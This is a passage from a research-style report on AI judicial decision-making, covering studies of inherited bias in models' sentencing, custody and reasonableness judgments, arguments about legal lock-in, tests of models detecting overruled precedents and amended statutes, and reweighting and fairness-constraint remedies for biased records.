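Models whose sentences were closer to those of the real judges tended to show more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest, based on this, that learning the patterns in real judgments makes a model more accurate but also teaches it the judges' biases. If so, this would be a case of bias inheritance, like the admissions program at St George's.

The finding is consistent with models inheriting bias from past records, but it doesn't show that they did. The researchers did not examine what the models had been trained on, or compare models that had learned from more biased judges with models that had learned from less biased ones. The correlation is also based on a small number of models that differ in many other ways.

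An alternative explanation is that random variation hides bias in the less accurate models. Bias is measured here by the number of attributes with a significant effect, not by the size of the effects. Random variation in a model's sentences makes the model less accurate and also makes small biases harder to detect. A more consistent model would therefore look both more accurate and more biased, even if its underlying bias were the same. Two other results support this explanation. Models with more inconsistent sentences had fewer significant biases, and so did models run at a higher randomness setting.

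Copying the judges' biases would also probably not improve accuracy much. A model that is wrong by more than five years on average would gain far more from getting the general level of sentences right than from reproducing a gap of a few percent between men and women.

Some of the models' biases probably came from text other than court judgments. Chinese judgments seldom mention a person's sexual orientation, for example, but it also affected the sentences some models gave. General web text contains many stereotypes about gay, poor and rural people, and a model could apply them to a criminal case without being trained on any judgments. To separate the two sources, researchers could train one copy of a model on real judgments and another on the same judgments with the sentencing gap between two groups removed. If the bias came from the judgments, it should be smaller in the second copy.

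### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares a model with professional judges on the same case. It repeats an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an hour to decide a simulated appeal. The appeal was based on the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army that commits war crimes is guilty only if he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

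Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges got a real precedent that did not require specific direction and so supported the conviction, while others got one that did require it and so supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn described this difference between the defendants as legally irrelevant. They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

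Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same materials and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and effects that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
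|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported it and 76% when it did not. The defendant's character made no significant difference. Human judges, by contrast, upheld the conviction much more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

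GPT-4o still often departed from the precedent, upholding the conviction about three times in four when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards upholding convictions, perhaps because its training text shows that appeals usually fail.

The evidence about the judges is limited because only 31 took part, about eight for each of the four versions. Most of the contrast with GPT-4o comes from the first row. The judges also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal (86%) than when it supported the conviction (65%), which is hard to explain except by chance. The 100 runs of one model show how stable its answers are, while the variation among judges reflects differences between people, so the runs are not comparable to 100 judges.

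### Impartiality or formalism

One can read the result as a success for the model. The defendant's personality was legally irrelevant, and only the judges let it influence their decisions. GPT-4o also never contradicted itself, whereas three of the judges voted to reverse after giving reasons for upholding the conviction. On this reading, a court that wanted to treat similar cases alike could benefit from using a model.

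Posner and Saran prefer to read the model as a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules mechanically. Many scholars think that good judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust or absurd result. The law students decided in much the same way as GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran argue that if the model was the better judge, the students were too, which they find implausible.

The argument based on the students is weaker than it looks, because students could be worse than judges at most parts of the job and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact. The experiment also can't show that the judges were exercising wise discretion. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so they differed in nationality as well as remorse, and the judges may have been acting on prejudice about nationality rather than showing mercy for remorse.

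None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o acts like a formalist because most writing about courts, including judges' own opinions, presents the law as a set of rules that judges simply apply. A model trained on this writing may learn the official account of judging and miss some of what influences judges. That could keep it from copying their prejudices, but the record also includes the outcomes of cases, and a model trained to predict them could still learn to favour the defendants whom judges favoured.

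Prompts did little to change GPT-4o's approach. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and asked it to take sympathy into account, its answers mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them. The defendant's character still didn't affect its decisions, and the effect of the precedent disappeared. His character did affect its answers when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

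They then repeated the original experiment with newer models, many of which could read the full documents. The results were closer to the students' than to the judges' in 12 of the 14 additional runs, all except the two runs of GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one setting. Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent model they tested, responded to precedent and not to sympathy, and its decisions were much further from the judges' than GPT-4o's were.

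OpenAI and Google have since replaced all of their models in this experiment. The hiring and lending tests by Vohra and Ravikiran used more recent models and found no reliable bias, but they did not involve deciding legal cases. JudiFair found no improvement with newer models, though it covered only models available by 2025. So it is uncertain how today's best models would do in this experiment or on JudiFair.

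### Deciding what is reasonable

Many legal questions have no precise rule. For instance, a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, and a judge or jury has to decide how long that is. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and to 500 people. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The participants were members of the public, so the results are more relevant to replacing jurors than to replacing judges.

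The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers, but they often differed from them in a consistent direction. These are some of the median answers.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |
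| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to favour the government and companies. Not every answer fits, since the models also answered that a city should charge less for a permit to hold a demonstration. In some cases, the models may have been reproducing existing law. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, which matches the models' median. Someone who asks a model what is reasonable may therefore get the current rule, even if most people would consider it too harsh.

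The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. This uniformity would make decisions more predictable, but it would also turn a flexible standard into nearly a fixed rule.

Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a degree than to those of other participants. This pattern appeared in every family of models, but on individual questions the models' answers were rarely much closer to one group's than to another's. Patel and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. If it holds up, replacing a mixed jury with a model would give less weight to the views of the groups whose answers differ most from the model's.

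### Custody, victims and prestige

The other recent experiments are smaller. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models how a Czech couple should divide the care of their children after a divorce. In each version, one parent had a serious problem, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the children. They called the parents either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. Each model answered 720 times, and 2,494 of the 2,880 answers were usable.

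The neutral version is a necessary baseline because the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less, which could justify a different share of care. The table shows the average share of care each model gave to the parent with the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent2 and Parent1.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra share for Eve |
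|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 14.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | −0.1 points |

Three of the models favoured the mother, while Llama 3.3's apparent preference for her disappears once the baseline is taken into account. The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

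The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is suspicious. When Eve had been violent towards Adam, the model gave her 68% of the care on average, but gave Parent2 only 30% for the same behaviour. The two figures add up to nearly 100%, so the model or the researchers' script may have assigned some of the shares to the wrong parent. This would be hard to check, since the researchers generally did not keep the full text of the answers.

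Czech courts also favour mothers, though less than they used to. They gave the mother sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while custody for both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. These figures can't show whether the models are more biased than the judges, because real families differ in ways that the invented couple did not. Harašta and colleagues were mainly interested in people who ask a chatbot for legal advice. A father who gets a pessimistic answer might give up a claim that a court would have accepted.

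Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, on biases that psychologists have found in people. Each model answered each version of a case about ten times. People tend to rate someone as more moral after learning that they have been a victim, and in an earlier study the increase was about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale. The models raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points, and most showed a stronger bias than people did.

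Prestige generally affected the models less than it had affected people. In the earlier human research, prestigious companies had to pay about three times as much compensation as ordinary ones. Four of the models awarded 1.6 to 2.1 times as much, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to the human figure. An expert witness's university also influenced the models less. When the defendant was a doctor instead of a receptionist, DeepSeek V3.1 added about a year to the sentence, compared with eight months in the human study, but the other models that answered showed little difference.

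The human figures come from earlier studies with different cases, so small differences between people and models mean little. The models' answers also varied widely between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, a spread much larger than the average effect of the company's prestige.

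## How automated judging and drafting could hold the law in place

In common law countries such as England, India and the United States, judges' decisions settle disputes and also become law for later cases, and judges change that law over time. A model that decides cases as judges did in the past might slow this change even if it treats every group alike.

### How courts and legislatures change the law

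A common law court generally has to follow precedents, which are earlier decisions by higher courts on the same point. A judge who thinks a precedent is wrong can sometimes *distinguish* the new case, by finding a difference that means the old rule does not apply. For example, if a precedent lets landlords evict tenants who keep animals, a judge might hold that it does not cover guide dogs. If judges make enough such exceptions, the rule can end up applying to very few cases.

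An appeal judge who is outvoted can publish a dissent, which may persuade a later or higher court. Volokh (2019) mentions in *Chief Justice Robots* that American lawyers jokingly call some dissents "judicial cert. petitions" because they read like requests for the Supreme Court to take the case.

A court can also *overrule* a precedent, which means telling courts to stop following it. Fewer than 1% of cases overrule another, according to *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021). *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a list of 236 instances in which the US Supreme Court explicitly did so between 1789 and 2025, about one a year. Courts can also modify a rule without discarding it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of free speech, where the Supreme Court's "clear and present danger" test of 1919 later became the current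 test of "imminent lawless action".

A legislature can replace a rule by passing a statute. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the new version usually governs only events that happen after it takes effect. Courts may therefore apply both versions for years.

### Slavery cases that courts still cite

Human courts also reuse tainted records. In *Citing Slavery* (2020), Justin Simard, a law professor at Michigan State University, found that judges still cite American cases in which enslaved people were parties or were the property in dispute. They cite these "slave cases" on contracts, property, evidence and many other subjects, mostly without mentioning slavery.

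In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court overturned the kidnapping conviction of a white man who had seized a Black family and forced them into slavery. Another 274 rulings have cited it since, according to The Daily Record's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025). Simard's *US laws created during slavery are still on the books* (Route Fifty, 2024) describes two judges who used the case without acknowledging that it arose from slavery. One used it to explain the limits of Congress's power over gambling on college sports, and the other used it in 2013 in a dispute about land an Indian tribe had acquired.

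A slave case can also influence the law through later cases that rely on it. *The Precedential Weight of Slavery* (Simard, 2023) describes the case of John Townshend, a Maryland slaveowner whose will freed the people he had enslaved. He believed God would punish him otherwise. His relatives argued that this belief was an insane delusion, and in 1848 the Maryland Court of Appeals struck down the will. American courts still apply the "insane delusion" rule that the case helped establish, and few recognise its origin.

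Simard estimates that 18% of all published American decisions are slave cases, cite one, or cite a case that does. Relatively few slave cases can produce such a figure. If every opinion cited 15 others, it would have up to 240 cases within two citations (15 + 15 × 15). If one citation in 1,000 went to a slave case, about 21% of opinions would then be within two citations of one by chance. Many of those links would have made no difference to the result. Simard also found that judges cite slave cases about as often as other cases of the same age from the same courts. This suggests that judges treat slave cases as ordinary law, which he objects to.

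Software may do the same. Lawyers use the databases Westlaw and LexisNexis to check whether a case is still good law, and *Citing Slavery* reports that neither flagged slave cases as questionable. A model that relied on their warnings would have had no signal to treat *Prigg* with caution. *The Bluebook*, an American guide to legal citation, now requires writers to say when a case they cite involved an enslaved person, but the rule does not cover modern cases like those that descend from Townshend's. Lawyers also disagree about the right remedy. Ziff (2023), responding to Simard, asks whether, when and how anyone should cite slave cases, and notes that lawyers have no obvious place to look for an answer.

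### Crootof's argument for lock-in

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks AI could make this conservatism worse. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) mainly concerns systems in which an AI assists a judge or makes a first decision that a judge can review. She uses "technological-legal lock-in" to mean the lock-in of rules and procedures, whereas Qiu and colleagues modelled the lock-in of public beliefs.

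She begins with the premise that people accept the law partly because it is predictable and partly because it adapts. Judges help the law adapt without anyone planning it, because they live in society, have new experiences and eventually retire.

Her next premise is that putting a rule into software locks in one interpretation of it. She cites an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. Given the same driving data, programs that followed the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those that followed its intent issued an average of 1.5. A police officer can move between these readings as attitudes change, but the software keeps using the one its programmers chose.

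Programmers can rewrite software, but Crootof expects institutions to make this difficult. Officials get used to a procedure, groups that benefit from it lobby to keep it, and other people may not realise that there was a choice. She compares this with American communities that used highways, railway tracks and zoning to reinforce segregation after 1948. The effects remain, but people easily forget that someone planned them.

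She adds that courts may not retrain a model often enough to keep up with new norms unless they have a legal duty and a budget to do so.

With her last premise, Crootof answers the objection that a judge can always override the system. Overrides are supposed to be for unusual cases, but when values change, the old rule starts to seem unfair in ordinary ones. American statutes used to punish crack cocaine far more severely than powder cocaine, and a judge who objected to that difference would have objected in case after case. Crootof also worries that judges will trust the system too much, lose practice in judging for themselves, or face more criticism when they depart from its advice.

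Virginia's judges often overrode the risk scores for young defendants as a group, which counts against this last premise, at least where judges are free to ignore the software. The premise about software is also weaker than it was in 2019, because a court can now change how a language model interprets a rule by rewriting the model's instructions. Someone still has to decide to do this, so Crootof's point about institutions still holds. But her argument is a prediction, and she gives no measurements of how fast the law changed in courts that adopted such systems.

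Crootof accepts that lock-in can be useful. Constitutions are deliberately hard to amend, and a society might want to protect some rights in the same way. She worries about who would choose what to protect. At present, a company with a product to sell often makes that choice, and even an elected legislature would be imposing its choices on its successors.

### From equitable to codified justice

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) argue in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* that AI changes what people want from courts. They distinguish *equitable justice*, which relies on discretion and moral judgment in the individual case, from *codified justice*, which applies standard rules uniformly.

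AI is better suited to codified justice, which applies set rules to measurable facts, so courts would probably adopt it first for decisions of that kind. Its low cost and apparent impartiality would then put pressure on courts to use it more widely. Considerations that are hard to record, such as a defendant's remorse, would count for less.

Legislatures might then rewrite the law to suit the technology. Some American definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", which calls for a moral judgment about the killer. If an AI could decide every other element of the crime, this one might look inefficient, and a legislature might replace it with something measurable. Comparisons with AI would also draw attention to the prejudice and inconsistency of human judges, whose job would lose prestige. As judges lost discretion, the law would lose a source of spontaneous change. Re and Solow-Niederman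 note that the US Supreme Court seemed to change its views immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. They doubt that an AI would change its views like this on its own.

This argument depends on people coming to prefer the kind of justice that AI provides, which could happen even if the AI is unbiased and easy to update. Early developments fit the argument only in part. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles disputes argued entirely in writing, where everything relevant is already on file, but China's Supreme People's Court and India's draft rules leave the decision to human judges. The change could also be an improvement, as Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledge, because discretion leaves more room for prejudice as well as mercy.

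### An illustration with 1,000 rulings

A hypothetical example can show when a model would keep a new legal standard from taking over. Suppose 900 of 1,000 past rulings follow an old standard and 100 follow a new one. Courts add 100 rulings a year, and judges now apply the new standard in 80% of the cases they decide.

Without a model, the new standard gains 80 rulings a year and the old one gains 20. The old standard's lead of 800 shrinks by 60 a year, so the new standard overtakes it in the fourteenth year.

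Now suppose a model decides some of the cases and always follows the majority of past rulings. If it decides 37.5 of the 100 cases each year, judges decide the other 62.5 and apply the new standard in 50 of them (80%). The remaining 50 rulings follow the old standard, so the old standard's lead never shrinks. If the model decides more than 37.5% of the cases, the lead grows.

A model could instead apply each standard in proportion to its share of past rulings, using the old standard 90% of the time when 90% of past rulings do. The table gives the year in which the new standard would become the majority standard, based on average results for this second kind of model.

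| Share of cases the model decides | Model follows the majority | Model draws in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Year 14 | Year 14 |
| 20% | Year 29 | Year 20 |
| 37.5% | Never | Year 30 |
| 50% | Never | Year 46 |
| 100% | Never | Never (the old standard's expected share stays at 90%) |

The last row in the right-hand column is the same urn process as in predictive policing. With 1,000 rulings already in the record, chance would rarely move the share by more than a couple of percentage points. If judges decide any fixed share of the cases, however small, the new standard eventually prevails, even if the model follows each standard in proportion to its share of past rulings, though this may take generations.

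Ignoring older rulings would speed up the change but would not alter the 37.5% limit. Suppose the majority-following model decided 20% of cases and looked only at the latest 500 rulings. If 450 of those followed the old standard at the start, the new standard would become the majority in the fourth year instead of the twenty-ninth. But if the model decided 37.5% of cases, each year's rulings would still split evenly between the two standards, and the new one would never become the majority.

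The share of cases a model must decide to block the new standard depends heavily on how often judges apply that standard. If judges applied it in every case they decided, the model would have to decide half of all cases. If they applied it in only 60% of their cases, perhaps because the model's decisions influenced them, about 17% would be enough.

The illustration's least realistic assumption is that all rulings count equally. A single supreme court judgment or statute can outweigh 900 lower-court judgments. The illustration therefore fits matters that the law leaves to discretion, such as how long a typical sentence should be or what counts as a reasonable delay. Practice on these questions can change case by case without any court announcing the change.

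### Noticing that a court has overruled a precedent

A supreme court's decision can end the old standard only if the model recognises that the decision overruled it. Zhang and colleagues gave five models the full text of each of the 236 overruling decisions, which had a median length of 17,607 words. In one task, the models had to name the case or cases that the decision overruled. In another, they had to say whether it had overruled a particular case, and could answer "unknown". A third task asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

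| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

GPT-5 confirmed the most overrulings but wrongly denied 55 others. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied only five and answered "unknown" 131 times. A judge would probably look up a case after getting "unknown" but might rely on an overruled precedent after a confident denial.

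Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high scores in the last column that the models used simple logic about dates instead of understanding the opinions. The scores may not show even that, because "false" was always the right answer in that column, and a model that gave it every time would have scored 100%. The very low scores in the other columns are strange too, because judges usually announce an overruling in explicit words, and *When Does Pretraining Help?* reports that even simple rules can generally detect such sentences when they appear alone. The weaker models may have struggled with the length of the opinions or with some detail of the set-up.

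The models did worse on old decisions than on recent ones. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82% of decisions since 1954 but in only 35% of those before 1882, although the earliest group had just 17 decisions. If newer models share this weakness, they would be least reliable on the oldest law. All five models are more than a year old, and stronger ones may do much better.

The test was also easier than ordinary legal research in one respect, because the models were given the overruling decision. A lawyer who finds an old case has to check whether a later one overruled it. The builders of a search tool for American public defenders decided against searching all case law partly for this reason. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unresolved research problem. The tool instead draws on internal documents that include alerts about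 overturned cases.

*Validate Your Authority* (2026) reports more optimistic findings from testing how well models classify a later court's treatment of a precedent. The leading models showed significant potential for this work but still made subtle mistakes. When a court corrected a party's overbroad reading of a precedent, for example, one model concluded that the court had limited the precedent itself.

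### Noticing that a statute has changed

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots for something close to stagnation. In 2018 India amended its law on *specific performance*, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Courts previously had discretion over whether to make such orders, and the amendment made them the normal remedy, with exceptions. On ten questions about specific relief and the amendment, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. On 20 questions about long-settled points of contract law, they scored between 80% and 100%.

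Training cutoffs do not easily explain this, since the amendment was years old and Perplexity searches the live web. John and colleagues suggest the cause was "precedent overfitting", in which the sheer number of older judgments outweighed the new statute. This resembles the majority-following model in the illustration. The chatbots also gave some wrong answers with high confidence. Across all 60 test questions, 32% of Meta AI's answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of at least nine out of ten.

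But ten questions are too few to establish the cause, and these ten may have been harder. The law was also partly unsettled. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ruled that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. John and colleagues thought a good answer should mention the uncertainty, yet their prompt required a definite verdict.

Models can also apply a new rule to facts that the old one governs, so someone whose dispute arose before a reform could lose a right that the old law gave them. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) put 312 questions about German statutes to five models, which sometimes made this mistake and sometimes applied a rule that the legislature had replaced. They conclude that reliable software has to treat dates as a hard constraint, for instance by filtering out versions of a statute that were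 not in force at the relevant time.

Giving a model documents to read does not remove the problem if the documents are old. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the prompt stated when the old evidence had stopped applying. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether models already have this information by asking when a version of a statute took effect and which version was in force on a given date.

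### What instructions and updates can change

A model that has learned the current law may still tend to preserve it. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in college admissions. Without further instructions, both models followed the Court's precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to apply originalism, which interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, both overruled the precedents. Both also changed their answers when given standard counterarguments.

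The test covered only two cases and two models, but it shows that a language model need not repeat the majority of past rulings. The default still matters because many users will never change it. Here the default favoured precedent, as one would expect from Crootof's argument. It also happened to favour the liberal side, while the real Court rejected the precedents on abortion and affirmative action, so stagnation has no fixed political direction.

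Coan and Surden argue that AI moves the moral and political choices in a case without removing them. Whoever selects the model and writes its instructions now makes some of those choices. A court system could change the instructions for every courtroom overnight, whereas replacing a generation of judges takes decades. This answers the claim that automated law must be slow to change, but it creates a different danger. A government could alter the law in thousands of cases without passing a statute or persuading a single judge. Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, warns that states could manipulate judicial software to influence political cases or impose harsher sentences on minorities. (Buckland, a former British justice secretary, has also sat as a part-time judge.)

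Higher courts could correct a model that keeps applying an old rule, but only if someone appeals, and the Dutch benefits cases showed that many people never do. Appeals would also accomplish less if the lower and higher courts used the same software. Volokh himself asks why anyone would have an AI program review a decision made by much the same program, although he adds that different designs might suit different levels of court.

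### Volokh's defence of AI judges

Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, thinks society should accept AI judges if their work is good enough. He proposes a competition in which an AI and perhaps ten human judges would write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts would evaluate the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The AI would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge's. In his view, it does not matter whether the AI really understands justice, because the panel has already found its decisions just.

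He would introduce AI gradually. It would first draft opinions for human judges, and if they almost never needed to revise its work, it could then decide cases itself, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. Businesses could try it earlier in arbitration. He thinks full AI judges in American federal courts would generally require a constitutional amendment.

In his reply to Re and Solow-Niederman, Volokh suggests holding a new competition every three years to replace AI judges that develop the law. If public values had changed, the human panel could choose an AI that reflected the change. The panel's members could serve staggered 18-year terms to avoid sudden swings. Volokh points out that human judges are also slow to change, because influential ones tend to keep the values they grew up with. An AI chosen by a more up-to-date panel might adapt faster.

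This is a good answer to the claim that AI judges must cause stagnation, but it depends on an institution that does not exist. Courts that simply bought software and kept it would get none of these benefits. Volokh also concedes that developing the law often requires predicting what a new rule will do, and that an opinion can persuade a panel even if its predictions turn out to be wrong. His comparison with human judges still applies, since people are bad at such predictions too.

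"An algorithm could've given us Dred Scott or Korematsu," says Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, in Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, but he doubts that it would recognise its moral error decades later. *Dred Scott* (1857) denied that Black Americans could be citizens, and *Korematsu* (1944) upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Human judges wrote both decisions and were slow to correct them. Undoing *Dred Scott* took a civil war and constitutional amendments, and the Supreme Court did not disown *Korematsu* until 2018. Axios reports that Volokh agrees human judges may still need to step in when a case calls for developing the law.

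### Consistency and disagreement

Many people would accept slower legal change in return for more equal treatment. Buckland cites research on American asylum cases in which one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If their cases were similar, the choice of judge could have decided whether a person had to leave the country. A model that treated all the applicants alike would remove this element of chance. Faster decisions would also help people waiting for a trial in England and Wales, where more than 60,000 Crown Court cases were outstanding at the end of 2022.

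However, a model can also be consistently wrong. Buckland gives the example of an AI that has learned to reject asylum seekers from Chad because earlier judges were biased against them. He also argues that AI adjudication "promotes legal stasis" because judges would no longer revise the law as they decide cases.

Consistency and legal change conflict most directly where disagreement between judges is useful. When two courts interpret a rule differently, a higher court can compare their reasoning and the results. If one model decided every case, its interpretation could become settled before anyone had tried another. That would be a loss on new or contested questions, but it matters much less for parking fines, where few people would want judges to experiment.

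### Writing new laws from old ones

Legislation is the most direct way to change a rule that courts keep following. But if legislatures use AI to draft it, old records could also influence the new law, for example through the text of existing statutes. A model asked to draft a standard clause will probably produce something like the clauses it has seen, including their faults. A new benefits law could then repeat the all-or-nothing repayment rule from the Dutch childcare scandal. Human drafters copy old statutes too, so a model would make the problem worse only if it copied more than they do or if people checked its work less carefully.

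Enforcement data could have a similar effect. If a ministry asked a model which neighbourhoods or offences needed tougher laws, and the model relied on arrest data, drug offences that officers found through heavy patrols would look like a reason to increase penalties. A biased patrol map affects where officers go tomorrow, but a statute based on the same data would apply until the legislature repealed it.

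Records of past public consultations also leave out people whose views nobody collected, which resembles the problem of selective labels. A model could summarise old responses to predict who will object to a proposal. If landlords' associations had always responded and tenants rarely had, its summary would cover the landlords' objections in detail and might indicate that tenants had few.

All three effects are predictions. The available measurements concern a simpler task, merging amendments into the text of a statute. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites tests in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. An error could be as minor as a misplaced comma, but if the model left in a repealed clause, officials who relied on the text would keep applying a rule that the legislature had abolished.

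AI could also speed up reform. A legislature that wanted to repeal an old clause could use a model to search for every statute that contains it.

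## Ways to stop old bias from being carried forward

An institution can act against old bias when preparing data, during training, when making decisions or, after the harm is done, in court. Some remedies were described earlier, such as predicting illness instead of cost, discarding part of the patrol data and adding new human labels. These depend on a better label or on data that the system has not influenced, and a lender that has only records of its own past loans often has neither.

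### Changing the weight of old records

Developers can keep a record but make some cases count for more than others. If each case has a weight w, training minimises

[w₁ × L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ × L(f(xₙ), yₙ)] ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)

To correct for selective labels, a lender can weight each old loan by one divided by the chance that an applicant with the same information on file was approved. If it approved 20% of the applicants with matching files, each approved applicant counts as five people. The lender needs the files of the people it refused, and its officers must not have relied on anything outside the files. It must also have approved at least a few applicants of every kind, or some kinds will have no loans to reweight.

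Weights can also even out past decisions between groups. Suppose a manager hired 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. A developer can give each hired woman a weight of 1.125, each rejected woman 0.917, each hired man 0.9 and each rejected man 1.1, which makes the weighted hiring rate 45% for both groups. The developer has to decide that the rates should have been equal, because the record cannot show that they should. The method also doesn't identify the ten women who lost a job to prejudice, so they keep the label "rejected" and the model still learns from it.

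If prejudice has faded over time, developers can give old records less weight, but this leaves them with less data. Suppose a lender has 100 records from each of the past ten years and halves the weight for every year of age. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision, is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If a lender gives old records less weight and its effective sample falls from 1,000 to about 300, a group that makes up 5% of the records goes from 50 to 15. If 80% of that group repay, the standard error of the estimated repayment rate rises from about 6 percentage points to about 10. Small groups, which may have suffered most from the old prejudice, therefore get the least reliable estimates. The lender also has to know roughly when its officers changed, because recent records from a prejudiced officer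 are no better than old ones. Giving old records less weight can also make a feedback loop worse, as it did in the policing urn model.

### Why a fairness constraint can miss the people left out

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and constrain the model. One common constraint, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, sets a separate score threshold for each group so that the equal-opportunity gap is zero. To use it, the developer has to know each person's group and trust the labels. Kallus and Zhou (2018) also point out, in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, that the developer can measure the gap only among people in the record, while the model will make decisions about everyone.

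Suppose two groups each have 100 creditworthy applicants, with the same spread of scores. In the past, the lender approved all 100 in group A but only the 50 highest scorers in group B. A developer now requires the model to approve 80% of the creditworthy people on record in each group. It approves 80 of 100 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B, so the measured gap is zero. But the model approves only 40% of all the creditworthy applicants in group B.

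The constraint caused the harm in this example. A single threshold for both groups would have approved 80 creditworthy people from each. But all 50 of group B's recorded members would have passed, which would have looked like favouritism in the records, so the constraint raised that group's threshold.

The general argument is short. For a given group and threshold, let R be the share of creditworthy people on record who score too low for approval, and let P be the same share among all creditworthy applicants. Write Δ for R − P. The model's approval rate among all creditworthy applicants is then

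1 − P = (1 − R) + Δ

The constraint makes 1 − R equal in both groups, so the remaining gap is Δ for group A minus Δ for group B. In the example, Δ is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for group A and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for group B, so the gap is 40 percentage points.

Lenders normally prefer applicants with high scores whatever their group, so Δ will often be negative for both groups. Kallus and Zhou prove that if Δ is lower for group B throughout a range of thresholds, any model that meets the constraint with thresholds in that range will disadvantage group B. The group that the old officers screened more harshly is then disadvantaged again. In bias reversal, by contrast, harsh screening helps a group by making it look better. The members on record look better than the rest in both cases, but here the developer responds by demanding more of the group.

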